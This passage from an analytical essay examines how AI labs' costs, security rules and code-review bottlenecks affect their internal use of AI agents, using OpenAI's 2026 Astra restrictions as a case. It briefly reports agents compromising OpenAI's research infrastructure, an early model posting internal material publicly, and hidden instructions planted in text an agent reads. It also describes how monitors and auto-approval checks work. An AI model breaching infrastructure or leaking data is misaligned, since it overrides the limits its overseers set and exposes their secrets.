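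| Who | Tokens per person per month |
|---|---|
| Median user at the median company, May 2026 (Jellyfish) | $81 |
| Average user, May 2026 (Jellyfish) | $248 |
| User at the 99th percentile, May 2026 (Jellyfish) | $2,452 |
| Start-up building AI infrastructure (Gergely) | About $3,000 |
| Median researcher, August 2026 (OpenAI) | Over $11,500 |
| Researcher at the 90th percentile, August 2026 (OpenAI) | Over $134,000 |

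OpenAI's median researcher used about 140 times as much AI as the typical user in Jellyfish's data. Part of the gap is due to timing, because Jellyfish's data is older and the typical user's spending had risen 16-fold in ten months. At that pace, it would have reached about $190 by mid-August, which would still leave a 60-fold gap.

Other estimates for ordinary firms are higher. Jellyfish's *How to Measure the True Cost of AI Coding Tools per Developer* cites a Gartner finding that nearly a quarter of technology leaders spend $200–500 per developer each month, and about 6% spend more than $2,000. DX's *AI coding assistant pricing and ROI guide (2026)* gives $200–600 a month, including subscriptions, for teams that use a mix of tools. OpenAI's median researcher used $600 worth of AI in a day, which matches the top of DX's monthly range.

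Stanford's *AI Spend Index* reports that spending varies by orders of magnitude between companies. An engineer at one financial technology firm told Gergely that some developers there were spending $500 a day on Claude Code, not far below OpenAI's median.

### What the computing costs the lab

A lab doesn't pay the API price for its own tokens. That price has to cover the chips and electricity that run the model, and it also helps pay for training, sales and profit. If half of it were margin, the median OpenAI researcher's token use would cost the company $300 a day instead of $600. When a lab finds a cheaper way to run its models, its staff also benefit immediately, while customers benefit only if the lab lowers its prices. The Information's *OpenAI Discovers New Way to Cut Inference Costs in Half* (2026) reported one such finding in June.

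But chips that are running agents for staff can't serve customers or train models at the same time. Economists call the value of the best use given up the opportunity cost, and here it depends on how busy the chips are. With the same invented margin, there are several possibilities:

- If the chips would otherwise sit idle, $600 worth of tokens costs the lab at most $300.
- If customers are waiting for capacity, the lab gives up $600 in sales.
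- If the chips could have trained a better model, the lab may give up more than $600.

When a lab is short of chips, using its own models may therefore cost it the full API price per token, or more, even though it isn't billed.

An episode at OpenAI suggests that computing there usually has another use. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments. Over the next week, computing for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while computing for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that the total fell by about 2%. They cover training and experiments, not the agents that staff use for daily work, but those agents also need chips, and so does serving customers. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* reports that the company has more than one billion active users.

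So cheap computing is only part of the reason labs use so much of it. OpenAI lets its researchers take up computing it could probably use elsewhere, which suggests that it values their work with agents very highly. A small improvement in a frontier model can benefit every product the lab sells, while few developers at a bank work on anything with comparable benefits.

### Could an ordinary firm afford it?

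One objection is that labs' results don't carry over to firms that pay for every token. A bank that gave 1,000 developers as many tokens as OpenAI's median researcher uses would owe $138 million a year, or $138,000 per developer. The founder of an infrastructure company told Gergely that its engineers cost $200,000–400,000 a year in cash pay. For an engineer on $300,000, the tokens would add 46% to the cost, so each engineer would have to produce about that much more value for the firm to break even.

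Some firms won't pay even much less than that. A games studio with about 5,000 employees hadn't rolled out Claude Code because $200 a month per developer seemed too expensive. A finance company set limits of around $100 per user, which people used up in three to five working days. Even companies spending more than $5 million a year on Claude told Gergely they had received no discount. Still, around half of the people Gergely interviewed said their companies were letting spending rise and starting to measure what they got for it.

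The usual reply is that the price of a given level of capability falls quickly, so ordinary firms can soon afford what only labs could justify before. If the same work cost a tenth as much, the median researcher's tokens would cost $13,800 a year, and the engineer on $300,000 would cover that by producing less than 5% more.

AI capability has become cheaper, but bills haven't fallen, because firms move to newer models and use more tokens. Jellyfish found that the same workload cost 40% more on Claude Opus 4.7 than on Opus 4.6, although the advertised price per token was the same, because the newer model split text into more tokens. Users' actual weekly costs rose by 15% to 21%. Gartner (2026) forecast that by 2028 AI coding would cost more than the average developer's salary, partly because it expected AI companies to raise their prices.

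Both sides can be right, because last year's capability gets cheaper while heavy use of the newest models gets more expensive. Falling prices let an ordinary firm do what a lab was doing a year or two ago, but by then the lab's staff have moved on to something more expensive. When work is too expensive for a firm at first, the wait for prices to fall is part of its adoption lag.

### When the supplier is the employer

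A lab using its own model skips the supplier checks and contract talks that delay adoption at a bank. It also doesn't have to worry that a supplier will raise prices or go out of business. The lab still has to make a budget decision, but only about how to divide the computing it already has.

Even without a purchase process, someone at the lab has to approve which data an agent may read and what it may change. A lab that holds customers' data has to keep its promises to them and, like a bank, comply with privacy law. Security teams can also restrict a model after people have started using it, as OpenAI's did with Astra.

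Ordinary firms now find it harder to finish the purchase process. A firm used to pay a fixed fee for each developer, so one approval could last a year. Now more of the price depends on use. GitHub moved every plan for its Copilot coding tool to usage-based billing on June 1, 2026, according to Jellyfish. Gartner advises firms to set token thresholds and rules for when a request must go to someone more senior. An engineering director at a large technology company told Gergely that they had to raise their budget limits several times in April.

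This makes purchasing a bigger continuing disadvantage than the work of signing one contract would suggest. A bank may be able to offer its developers a better model without new legal work, but they can't get much from it if their tokens run out in the first week of the month. Lab staff may face limits too, particularly when chips are short, but OpenAI evidently lets some researchers use $7,000 of tokens a day.

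It is hard to say how many months these advantages save a lab. Purchasing can't be the main cause of delay everywhere, since OpenAI's staff were slow to switch to Codex even though they didn't have to buy it. Small companies can also avoid much of the purchase process. The start-up with seven developers increased its monthly spending from about $200 to $3,000 per developer in half a year, and its founder had no plans to slow down.

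## How do security rules slow AI use inside labs?

A lab that uses its own models doesn't have to vet an outside supplier, but it has more worth stealing than most companies. Its security team can also take a model away from staff who are already using it. Security rules don't seem to have slowed the use of agents on ordinary product code much. They matter more for the newest models and the most secret research. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI shut down part of its training infrastructure, paused some training for two weeks, and then confined its Astra model to its more secure research environments.

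### What a lab has to protect

A lab's most valuable files hold its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would want them. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but someone with a copy of a frontier model's weights could probably run it for less than half a cent per thousand tokens, without the developer's restrictions.

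Protecting a model's weights need not slow staff down much. Engineers can use the model through an interface that doesn't expose the weights, and the files are terabytes in size, so copying them is hard to hide.

Training methods are harder to guard. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up to the earlier RAND report, that some of the most valuable methods are simple enough to leak in a casual conversation. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a stolen method could save a rival a lot of money. Employees carry these methods in their heads, and labs also keep them in code, documents and chat messages. Access to those same records makes a coding agent useful, so a rule that keeps thieves away from the records can easily keep agents away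 too.

Research code may also contain passwords and other credentials. In May 2026, attackers compromised TanStack, a widely used open-source library, and used it to compromise two OpenAI employees' devices. They took some credentials from code repositories, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says no user data breached after security issue with open-source library* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that they had reached its users' data.

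An agent that can read and run code makes all of this harder to protect, especially if it can send data elsewhere. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may show secret code to an employee who isn't allowed to open it. An outsider can also hide instructions in something the agent reads. And an agent can leak material without an attacker, as when an early version of Mythos Preview posted internal technical material on a public website.

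### RAND's five levels

RAND's 2024 report defined five levels of security for model weights, according to the kind of attacker each should stop. The 2026 report added a parallel set for training methods and described how much each level would interfere with ordinary work.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Attackers' rough resources | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Very small |
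| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Very small |
| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal staff | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Noticeable |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Changes how the organisation works |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Severe, including limits on travel and no remote work |

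Disloyal staff are at level 3 because they already have access, even though they have far less money than a criminal group. A lab can also choose different levels for different things, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods.

The last column is based on judgement informed by 20 experts at RAND's workshop, not on measured delays. The experts largely agreed that the strictest measures were expensive, but disagreed about whether the extra security was worth the lost productivity.

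OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out the company's current security standard without using RAND's levels. Most of its measures look like RAND's level 3, and a few are closer to level 4. Although RAND designed its levels to stop people from stealing secrets and OpenAI wrote its new rules largely to contain its own models, both restrict an agent's access to files and web pages in much the same way.

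### Where the delay comes from

Under need-to-know rules, people can open only the material their work requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with an invented researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data and wants to know how her choices affect another team's secret training recipe. Without restrictions, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel. At level 2, Chen asks her manager, who asks the other team's leader, who shares a summary. At level 3, the recipe's owner has to approve the exchange, and someone with access writes a version that leaves out the techniques. A monitoring system then raises an alert because the two teams have never exchanged material before.

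An agent could normally answer Chen's question in a minute by searching the codebase. But letting the agent open the recipe for her would defeat the restriction, so getting an answer could take days. Anthropic's Claude Tag would also know less about research if research teams closed their chat channels.

Labs can also restrict who uses their most advanced internal models. Stix and colleagues recommend tiers of access based on whether people need the models for their work and possibly on security clearance. Staff in a lower tier would lose some or all of their head start over ordinary firms.

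Need-to-know rules can also slow improvements to in-house tools. At level 2, a lab has to review any use of its secret methods as training data and keep models trained on them within the same security boundary. So if an engineer's failed task involved a secret method, the lab can't automatically use that task to train its next public model.

Sandboxes, or isolated computing environments, limit what a program can reach if something goes wrong. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for any work that runs code written by a model. Moving existing work into the new environment causes much of the delay, because someone has to find out which files, services and permissions it relied on and replace those no longer allowed. After the move, an agent can work quickly until it needs something from outside the sandbox.

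Programmers constantly look up error messages and download libraries. Limits on outgoing data can block both, since even a web search sends information out. At security level 3, staff must review each outside library before using it and stay on a fixed version until someone approves an update. The TanStack attack is a good argument for this rule. At security level 4, the operating system also tracks anything derived from a restricted file, so if an agent reads a restricted document and writes notes on it, the notes are restricted too.

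Requiring a second person's approval slows agents proportionally more than people, because agents work faster. Suppose a task includes four steps that a colleague must approve, and each approval takes half an hour. Those two hours add 12.5% to the time of a person who would otherwise take 16 hours, but double the time of an agent that would otherwise take two. A researcher with several agents can work with another one while waiting, so the researcher loses less than the full two hours. RAND's framework reserves two-person access for the most sensitive methods, at level 4. Its milder rule at level 3 gives administrators special permissions for a stated reason and removes them automatically after a set time.

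Recording what an agent did takes very few resources, but checking the records takes more. OpenAI's detectors examine every token a monitored model generates and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this takes about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored, though the figure varies a lot. With a fixed number of chips, a 20% overhead reduces the work a lab can do by about 17% (1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.83).

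Monitoring can also interrupt work that turns out to be fine. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

Labs can automate some of these checks, as Anthropic has with Claude Code's auto mode, and OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon. A model can approve a routine request in seconds at any hour. I'd guess labs will be slower to let a model decide who can see their most valuable secrets.

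### OpenAI's summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On July 20, it temporarily shut down the container service it used for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that often requires models to run code. A container is a package that holds a program and whatever it needs to run.

The company also paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed each kind of work to decide whether it could safely resume. Some work could restart under the new rules, while other work needed changes first.

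Computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted. OpenAI paused this training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that other research and product work continued, and that OpenAI had never before paused any AI development over safety concerns. According to Axios, OpenAI's technical staff said at a security conference in early August that the company was also slowing down testing.

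OpenAI introduced a second set of restrictions for Astra. By August 7, early tests had left the company unable to rule out that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes measures that included isolated testing, less access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for Astra's weights. The company paused any internal activity involving Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

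Getting everything up to the new standard took weeks. On August 18, many of Astra's workloads were still paused, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first. It didn't restart its largest reinforcement learning run until August 28, more than five weeks after the container shutdown. On September 1, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

These restrictions came during the period when staff had access to Astra before the public did. Astra's release began on September 3, 27 days after the August 7 restrictions, and some work with the model was on hold for at least 11 of those days. Most of the paused work that OpenAI describes was training and testing, so we can't tell from this how many engineers lost Astra as a coding tool. Still, the pause shows that the time between internal access and public release can overstate how much a lab used a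 model before its release.

### What happened to the computing

OpenAI's figures show a 59.2% cut in computing for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models in the week after August 7. A 17.2% rise in computing for reinforcement learning on other models made up for about 85% of that cut. These figures imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of all reinforcement learning computing before the cut.

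Suppose OpenAI was using 100 units of computing for all this work before the restrictions, and A of them were for Astra-class models. Astra lost 0.592 × A units. The other models had 100 − A units and gained 17.2% of that. Since the gain was 85% of the loss:

0.172 × (100 − A) = 0.85 × 0.592 × A

This gives A = 25.5, so Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total.

| | Before | Week after August 7 | Change |
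|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 | −15.1 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 | +12.8 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 | −2.3 |

OpenAI rounded the 85%, but this hardly matters. If the true figure were between 80% and 90%, the total would have fallen by 1.4% to 3.2%.

A severe restriction on one model barely reduced the total computing in use. The chips could run other models, researchers had other experiments waiting, and OpenAI says staff reported finding new uses for the computing that could no longer go to Astra. The number of experiments per active experimenter in August was also the highest in data going back to January 2025, although OpenAI had much more computing by then.

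By contrast, OpenAI says the container shutdown in July sharply reduced computing for reinforcement learning as a whole, though it doesn't give a percentage. That makes sense, because many models shared the service, so switching to another model wouldn't have helped. Restricting infrastructure that every project needs can slow all of them, whereas work can mostly move elsewhere when only one model is restricted. The August figures alone would therefore understate how much security rules slowed work that summer.

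The August figures also cover only a single week and only the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed. The 59.2% cut came after Astra's computing had already fallen, and most of what remained between July 20 and August 6 was for testing the new safety and security measures. A quarter is therefore Astra's share just before the second set of restrictions, and its normal share may have been larger.

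Computing is only an input to research, and researchers had presumably been using Astra because they thought it was the best use of those chips. If the 12.8 units that moved to other models were worth only half as much there, the loss would be equivalent to 8.7 units of work on Astra, not 2.3. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the actual fraction. Researchers may learn nearly as much about a new training method from experiments on a slightly older model, but those experiments can't improve Astra itself.

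OpenAI presents the same numbers as evidence that computing is flexible. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* is more sceptical, adding that they also measure how much a safety restriction achieves inside a company that wanted it to work. Restricting one model does little to slow AI research as a whole, but a 2% fall in computing is a small loss if the aim is to keep a dangerous model contained while research continues.

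The effect on adoption is narrower. Staff who lose access to Astra can go back to their previous model and keep working, but they stop learning what Astra can do. This lengthens their adoption lag for Astra even if their overall use of AI stays the same. The restrictions didn't prevent heavy use of AI at OpenAI. Its researchers were using agents more than ever in mid-August, while the restrictions were in place, though they might have used them even more without the new rules.

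OpenAI released Astra with monitoring similar to its internal system, and warned that this could slow, pause or stop legitimate work. If the monitoring interrupts a task, a customer in ChatGPT or Codex may have to review an action before the model continues, while a task sent through the API stops. Ordinary firms therefore face some of the same delays, which makes them less of a disadvantage for the lab.

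### Keeping the data in-house

A lab using its own model doesn't have to send its code to another AI company. Having to send code out is one of the main reasons an ordinary firm reviews a supplier's security, and for very sensitive work no review may be good enough. RAND's level 4 prohibits developers working with secret methods from using an outside company's cloud-based coding assistant. A chip designer that followed this rule would have to run a model on its own machines or go without, while a lab could keep using its best model by running it inside the protected environment.

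This advantage has limits. Labs rent some of their computing from cloud companies, so their data isn't always in their own buildings. Each additional environment that runs a model may also need a copy of its weights, which the security team must then guard. And the advantage disappears when a lab's engineers prefer a rival's tool. Google, for example, cited security when it barred most of its staff from using Claude Code and Codex.

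For product code, keeping the data in-house probably helps a lab more than its security rules hurt it. Most of this code reveals little about how to train a frontier model, so the lab can give agents broad access to it under rules that resemble RAND's first two security levels. Anthropic's product team was getting 65% of its code from Claude Tag by June 2026, which would be hard if agents were constantly waiting for permission. The advantage over a typical firm may still be modest, since most British businesses said worries about data security hadn't delayed their use of AI. The advantage over a bank is larger, because a bank's security review can take months.

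For the most secret research, the rules probably hurt a lab more than avoiding an outside supplier helps it. An agent is most helpful when it can read everything relevant and try things without asking, and strict security limits both. At level 5, RAND's top security level, each person working on the most sensitive methods would belong to one closed group and have no access to the others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this particularly difficult in AI because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. An agent confined to one group would have the same problem. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a proposed standard for data centres based on level 5, calls for security rules that take productivity into account.

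Security rules don't yet seem to be slowing AI use in most of the labs' research. Anthropic's pretraining team was already using Claude Code in August 2025, although pretraining is among the most secret work a lab does, and OpenAI's researchers were using agents heavily a year later. Secrecy is more likely to slow AI use in the future, if labs tighten their rules as their models and methods become more valuable.

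An ordinary firm with secrets as valuable as a lab's, such as a defence contractor, might also split its staff into closed groups and cut its computers off from the internet, but unlike the lab, it wouldn't have its own frontier model to use offline. But few ordinary firms have secrets that need this much protection, so most can give a coding agent access to all of their code with less risk than a lab would take.

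## How do habits, limited attention and code review slow lab staff down?

Security rules leave most lab engineers free to use agents on ordinary code. Their use of agents then depends on which tasks they choose to delegate and how much of the agents' work they can keep up with. In 2025, many of Anthropic's engineers were still working out what to delegate. By 2026, they were producing code faster than people could review it.

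### What staff keep for themselves

In the 53 interviews Anthropic held with its staff in August 2025, people said they gave Claude tasks that were dull, easy to check or separate from the rest of a project. They also gave it code whose quality didn't matter much, such as throwaway scripts. They kept high-level decisions for themselves, along with designs that depended on taste or on knowing the organisation.

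Short tasks often weren't worth delegating to Claude. One person probably wouldn't use it for anything likely to take less than ten minutes. Someone has to describe even a small task and check the result. If that takes eight minutes, delegating a ten-minute job saves two minutes, while delegating a two-hour job saves almost two hours.

Another employee thought the biggest obstacle was the "cold start problem". An engineer who has worked on a system for years knows things about it that nobody has written down, such as why a strange-looking setting must not change. Claude starts without that knowledge, and explaining it can take the engineer longer than doing the job alone.

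The people who know a codebase best may gain least from delegating work on it, and they may be right not to delegate. Anthropic points out that METR found similar conditions, including large codebases that developers knew well, when it studied why AI had slowed some programmers down. An engineer who keeps a task that Claude would have slowed down isn't adding to the adoption lag.

Enjoyment is a less practical reason to do a task without Claude. One interviewee was less likely to use Claude for more exciting work. This probably didn't reduce overall use much. Survey respondents said 44% of their work with Claude was on tasks they wouldn't have enjoyed, so they might have liked more than half of it.

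A few engineers sometimes avoided Claude on purpose to stay in practice. They need their own skills to supervise it. A security engineer recalled Claude proposing a clever solution that was dangerous in a way only an experienced person would have noticed.

### How much they could fully delegate

More than half of the respondents to the Anthropic survey said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. This was the lowest of five bands, so people who could delegate nothing gave the same answer as people who could delegate a fifth. Respondents may also have understood "fully delegate" differently. Some probably took it to mean work that needed no checking, and others work that needed only a quick look.

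In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development under supervision, and none of the work was fully autonomous. This is the closest later figure to the survey's, though it measures something slightly different. The average share of work fully delegated was still roughly zero a year later if full delegation means no supervision, but had risen to just above the survey's lowest band if it allows light supervision.

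Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026. Staff who had said six months earlier that they could fully delegate 10% or 20% of their work were therefore probably using a looser definition, or thinking of small tasks within a larger job.

### Trust takes time

Many interviewees started with simple questions and gradually gave Claude harder work. One engineer compared this to using Google Maps at first only for unfamiliar routes, then for the last mile of familiar ones, and eventually for the daily commute. Similarly, the engineer at first asked Claude for code in SQL, a database language they didn't know, but not in Python, which they did.

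Trying a new model takes time away from other work. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand. Trying it with the model takes one hour, including checking, and if the model fails, the engineer still has to do the task by hand. On average, trying the model saves time if it succeeds more than a third of the time. But an engineer whose deadline is in three and a half hours can't risk the four hours that a failure would take, even if the model would probably succeed. Colleagues may benefit from learning what the model can do, but the engineer is the one who risks missing the deadline.

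The best data on how trust develops come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers Claude Code users in general, most of whom don't work at a lab. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%.

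Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work Claude does between one stop and the next), compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. People who let Claude run without approving each action can't stop a mistake by refusing permission, so they have to watch for trouble and step in. The most common reason for interrupting was to correct Claude or give it missing technical context, so the cold start problem still takes up attention after people decide to delegate.

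The users with 750 sessions were unusual, though. The study's data on experience cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the study on February 18, 2026. To reach 750 sessions by then, a person had to average about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted Claude more from the start, in which case experience changed their behaviour less than it appears to have.

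Anthropic also concluded that its models could work with more autonomy than people were giving them, and called the gap a "deployment overhang". Its main evidence was that the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that people were also learning to use capabilities the models already had.

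This is reasonable evidence that some gap existed, but it doesn't show how big the gap was. Improvements to Claude Code or a change in who was using it could also have produced smooth growth. Anthropic notes METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. But the five hours is a measure of how hard the tasks are, and an agent might finish one in 40 minutes. Some of the gap was also sensible caution, since someone still has to check the work of a model that fails half the time on such tasks.

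Anthropic staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Better models could explain much of the drop in interventions, even if staff's trust in Claude didn't change.

In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default replacement for most permission requests in Claude Code, on its individual and team plans and for all use inside the company (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Users had been approving 97% of these requests, probably often without reading them. In an experiment, Anthropic swapped one request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers caught it, while the automated check caught 89%. Testers had less reason to be careful than engineers working on their own code. Still, the share who caught the command fell from about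 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, so asking people to approve everything seems to be a poor use of their attention.

### Eight times the code

At most software companies, a colleague reads each proposed change before it goes into the shared code. This worked when writing code took longer than reading it. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) reported that code output per engineer had tripled in a year, that review had become a bottleneck, and that reviewers were skimming many changes instead of reading them carefully. In June, Anthropic reported that output per engineer had reached eight times its 2024 level by the second quarter.

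In an invented example, an engineer writes 500 lines of code a week and spends five hours reviewing another 500 written by colleagues. Everyone's output then rises eightfold.

| | Before | Eight times the code, same hours | Eight times the code, same care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines to review each week | 500 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Hours spent reviewing | 5 | 5 | 40 |
| Seconds per line | 36 | 4.5 | 36 |

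If review hours stay fixed, each line gets an eighth of the attention, but reading as carefully as before would take engineers' entire working week. They could also review 500 lines carefully and leave 3,500 waiting, but then the queue would grow every week. In *The Final Bottleneck* (2026), the software engineer Armin Ronacher points out that many changes in an overflowing queue never get merged, because they go out of date as the code around them changes. He suggests that some projects will have to limit how many changes they accept.

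### Automated review

Anthropic responded by having Claude review the code too. When an engineer proposes a change, several agents look for bugs at the same time, then check each other's findings to remove false alarms and rank the remaining bugs by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes on average. The share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after Anthropic introduced the system.

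Anthropic reports that engineers marked fewer than 1% of the system's findings as wrong. The true share may be higher, because an engineer in a hurry may ignore a bad comment without marking it. In one case, the system flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have stopped a service from checking who its users were. The engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it.

Anthropic also tested an automated reviewer on old code. It would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site, before they reached users. Engineers and existing checks had missed those bugs, so this is an improvement on human review.

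Catching a third of the bugs isn't enough to make up for eight times the code, though. If bugs per line stayed the same, 5.3 times as many bugs as before would still get through, and the automated reviewer would have to catch seven in eight to keep the total from rising. The actual number could be lower, because the reviewer has probably improved and many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code is now about as good as people's. It could also be higher, because the calculation assumes that human reviewers still catch as many bugs per line while reading much faster.

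In March, the automated reviewer could comment on a change but not approve it. By June, according to Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026), the Claude Code team was reserving human review for work that needed particular expertise, such as legal questions and security-sensitive code. In October, Wang (2026) wrote in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that the team aimed to spend as little time on human review as it could without causing more incidents or having to undo more changes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) describes a process in which the need for human approval depends on how risky a change is.

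The team redesigned much of the process within about seven months of noticing a bottleneck. Agents can also keep reviewing when nobody is at work. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions one change that went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight.

Incidents and reverts are worth tracking, but they reveal a problem only after something has visibly gone wrong. Code that works today may be hard to change next year because nobody understands it. InfoQ reports that Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's code and that nobody on the team has a complete picture of it. Many large software projects were already too big for one person to know fully, but someone had usually written and understood each part.

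Ronacher doubts that automation can remove this bottleneck. He argues that a machine can't take responsibility for its work, so a person has to, and that person needs to understand what the machine produced. The Claude Code team does hold people responsible for the changes they merge, under the principle "You land it, you own it". It's still unclear whether people can properly take responsibility for code they have barely read, and the team has an interest in concluding that they can, because it also builds the reviewer.

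### More ideas than anyone can pursue

Anthropic's staff also run short of attention before any code reaches review. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that 80% of delays in the company's Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person. If an agent needs ten minutes of someone's attention for every hour it runs, one person can keep at most six agents busy, and only if they do nothing else and the requests never overlap. If each agent needed only five minutes, the limit would be 12, so fewer interventions per session can matter as much as a faster model.

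Now that models can write code quickly, some of the work has shifted to deciding what to build. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its employees were coming up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company could pursue. Building a prototype may take an afternoon, but somebody still has to try it, compare it with the alternatives and maintain it if people start to rely on it.

Planning has become harder too. Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for Claude Code, says the team once wrote a good six-month plan that was out of date by the third month. The team now builds prototypes, gives them to colleagues and plans as it goes. Fung also says old processes rarely go away on their own, even after the reason for them has gone. The median Anthropic employee spent 20% more time in meetings in 2026 than a year earlier, perhaps partly because people had more work to coordinate.

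Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, says in ShiftMag's *OpenAI Shares How They’re Turning Engineers into AI Team Leads* that the team's slowest step was at first writing code, and then became reviewing it. After that, the difficulty was often working out what users needed.

### A habit that changed within months

People can change how they work quickly. Office-hours attendance and help-channel posts fell at OpenAI, which suggests that its researchers began asking colleagues for technical help less often within a few months in 2026. OpenAI says its staff find coding agents very good at fixing problems with research infrastructure, which had been one cause of slow research. One team ended its office hours to spend more time improving its systems.

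Debugging habits were unusually easy to change. A researcher whose experiment has crashed can ask an agent immediately instead of waiting for a colleague, and can soon see whether the suggested fix works. The code and error messages often contain the context the agent needs, so the researcher has less to explain. Few people enjoy debugging enough to want to keep doing it themselves.

Staff who ask Claude instead of a colleague get help faster and owe nobody a favour, but they lose a reason to talk to each other. One Anthropic employee described work as having run on a "gift economy" of small favours, each of which made colleagues more aware of one another. In the 2025 interviews, a senior engineer was sad that junior staff came with fewer questions, but accepted that they were learning faster. If researchers stop asking one another for help, they may also take longer to notice that two of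 them have the same problem.

### Which of these problems are worse in a lab?

Most of these obstacles occur in any company that writes a lot of software. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe. Of those surveyed, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations relied on agents to review code that the agents had written. The survey's sponsor sells automated code review, so it had a reason to want these results.

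In a much larger study of ordinary firms, the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton examined the work of 720,542 engineers at 655 companies. Woodruff (2026) discusses their paper in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. He had argued that companies now produce code faster than developers can read it, and he found that the paper supported this main point but corrected one of his other claims.

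Labs have some advantages in dealing with the review bottleneck. Anthropic used its automated reviewer for months before customers could, and it can afford to run the reviewer on nearly every change. Customers pay about $15–25 per review. The average user in Jellyfish's data used $248 of tokens in a month, which would cover only 10 to 16 reviews. The cold start problem may also be milder in a lab, at least where staff keep their discussions in channels that an agent can search.

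Frequent new models are a bigger problem for labs than for ordinary firms. Suppose an engineer needs ten hours to learn what each model can do. An engineer who gets a new one every quarter spends 40 hours a year on this, compared with ten at a firm that changes models once a year. Lab staff may also have to adjust to several unfinished versions before a release. The new models are better, and much of what staff learned about the last one still applies, but some of it will be wrong.

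Old habits have slowed even Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code. In a December 2025 post quoted in *Are We In A Coding Overhang?*, he described starting to track down a memory problem by hand with the usual tools. A colleague asked Claude instead, and it found the cause and proposed a fix on its first attempt. Cherny wrote that something like this happened most weeks. He thought newer colleagues, including recent graduates, sometimes used the model best because they had no memories of what older models couldn't do.

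Frequent model changes make experience with AI less valuable. An engineer who rightly decided in late 2025 that Claude couldn't handle open-ended problems would usually have been wrong by May 2026, and could have found out only by trying again. Developers at ordinary firms who always use the newest public model have to relearn what it can do nearly as often as lab staff. A bank that stays with one model for a year avoids most of this relearning, but its staff go without the better models in the meantime.

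## Is frontier AI research too new for the models to help with?

Some of a lab's work may be unlike anything a new model has learned from, however often staff retry their tasks on it. Models learn largely from published text and code. A lab's most valuable research runs on secret code and tests ideas that nobody has written up, so AI should help least with the work that labs most want to speed up. Researchers made a version of this argument before coding agents worked well. In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers who thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, partly because ideas have to be new.

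Research can be new to a model in several ways. The code may be unfamiliar because the lab keeps it private. The idea may be untried, or at least unpublished. Or the scale may be new, since a lab training its largest model yet can't look up how a method behaves at that size. Only some of this is special to labs. Unfamiliar code is as much a problem for a bank, whose payment software is also private, but a bank has little need for an untested way of training a model.

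### Unfamiliar code

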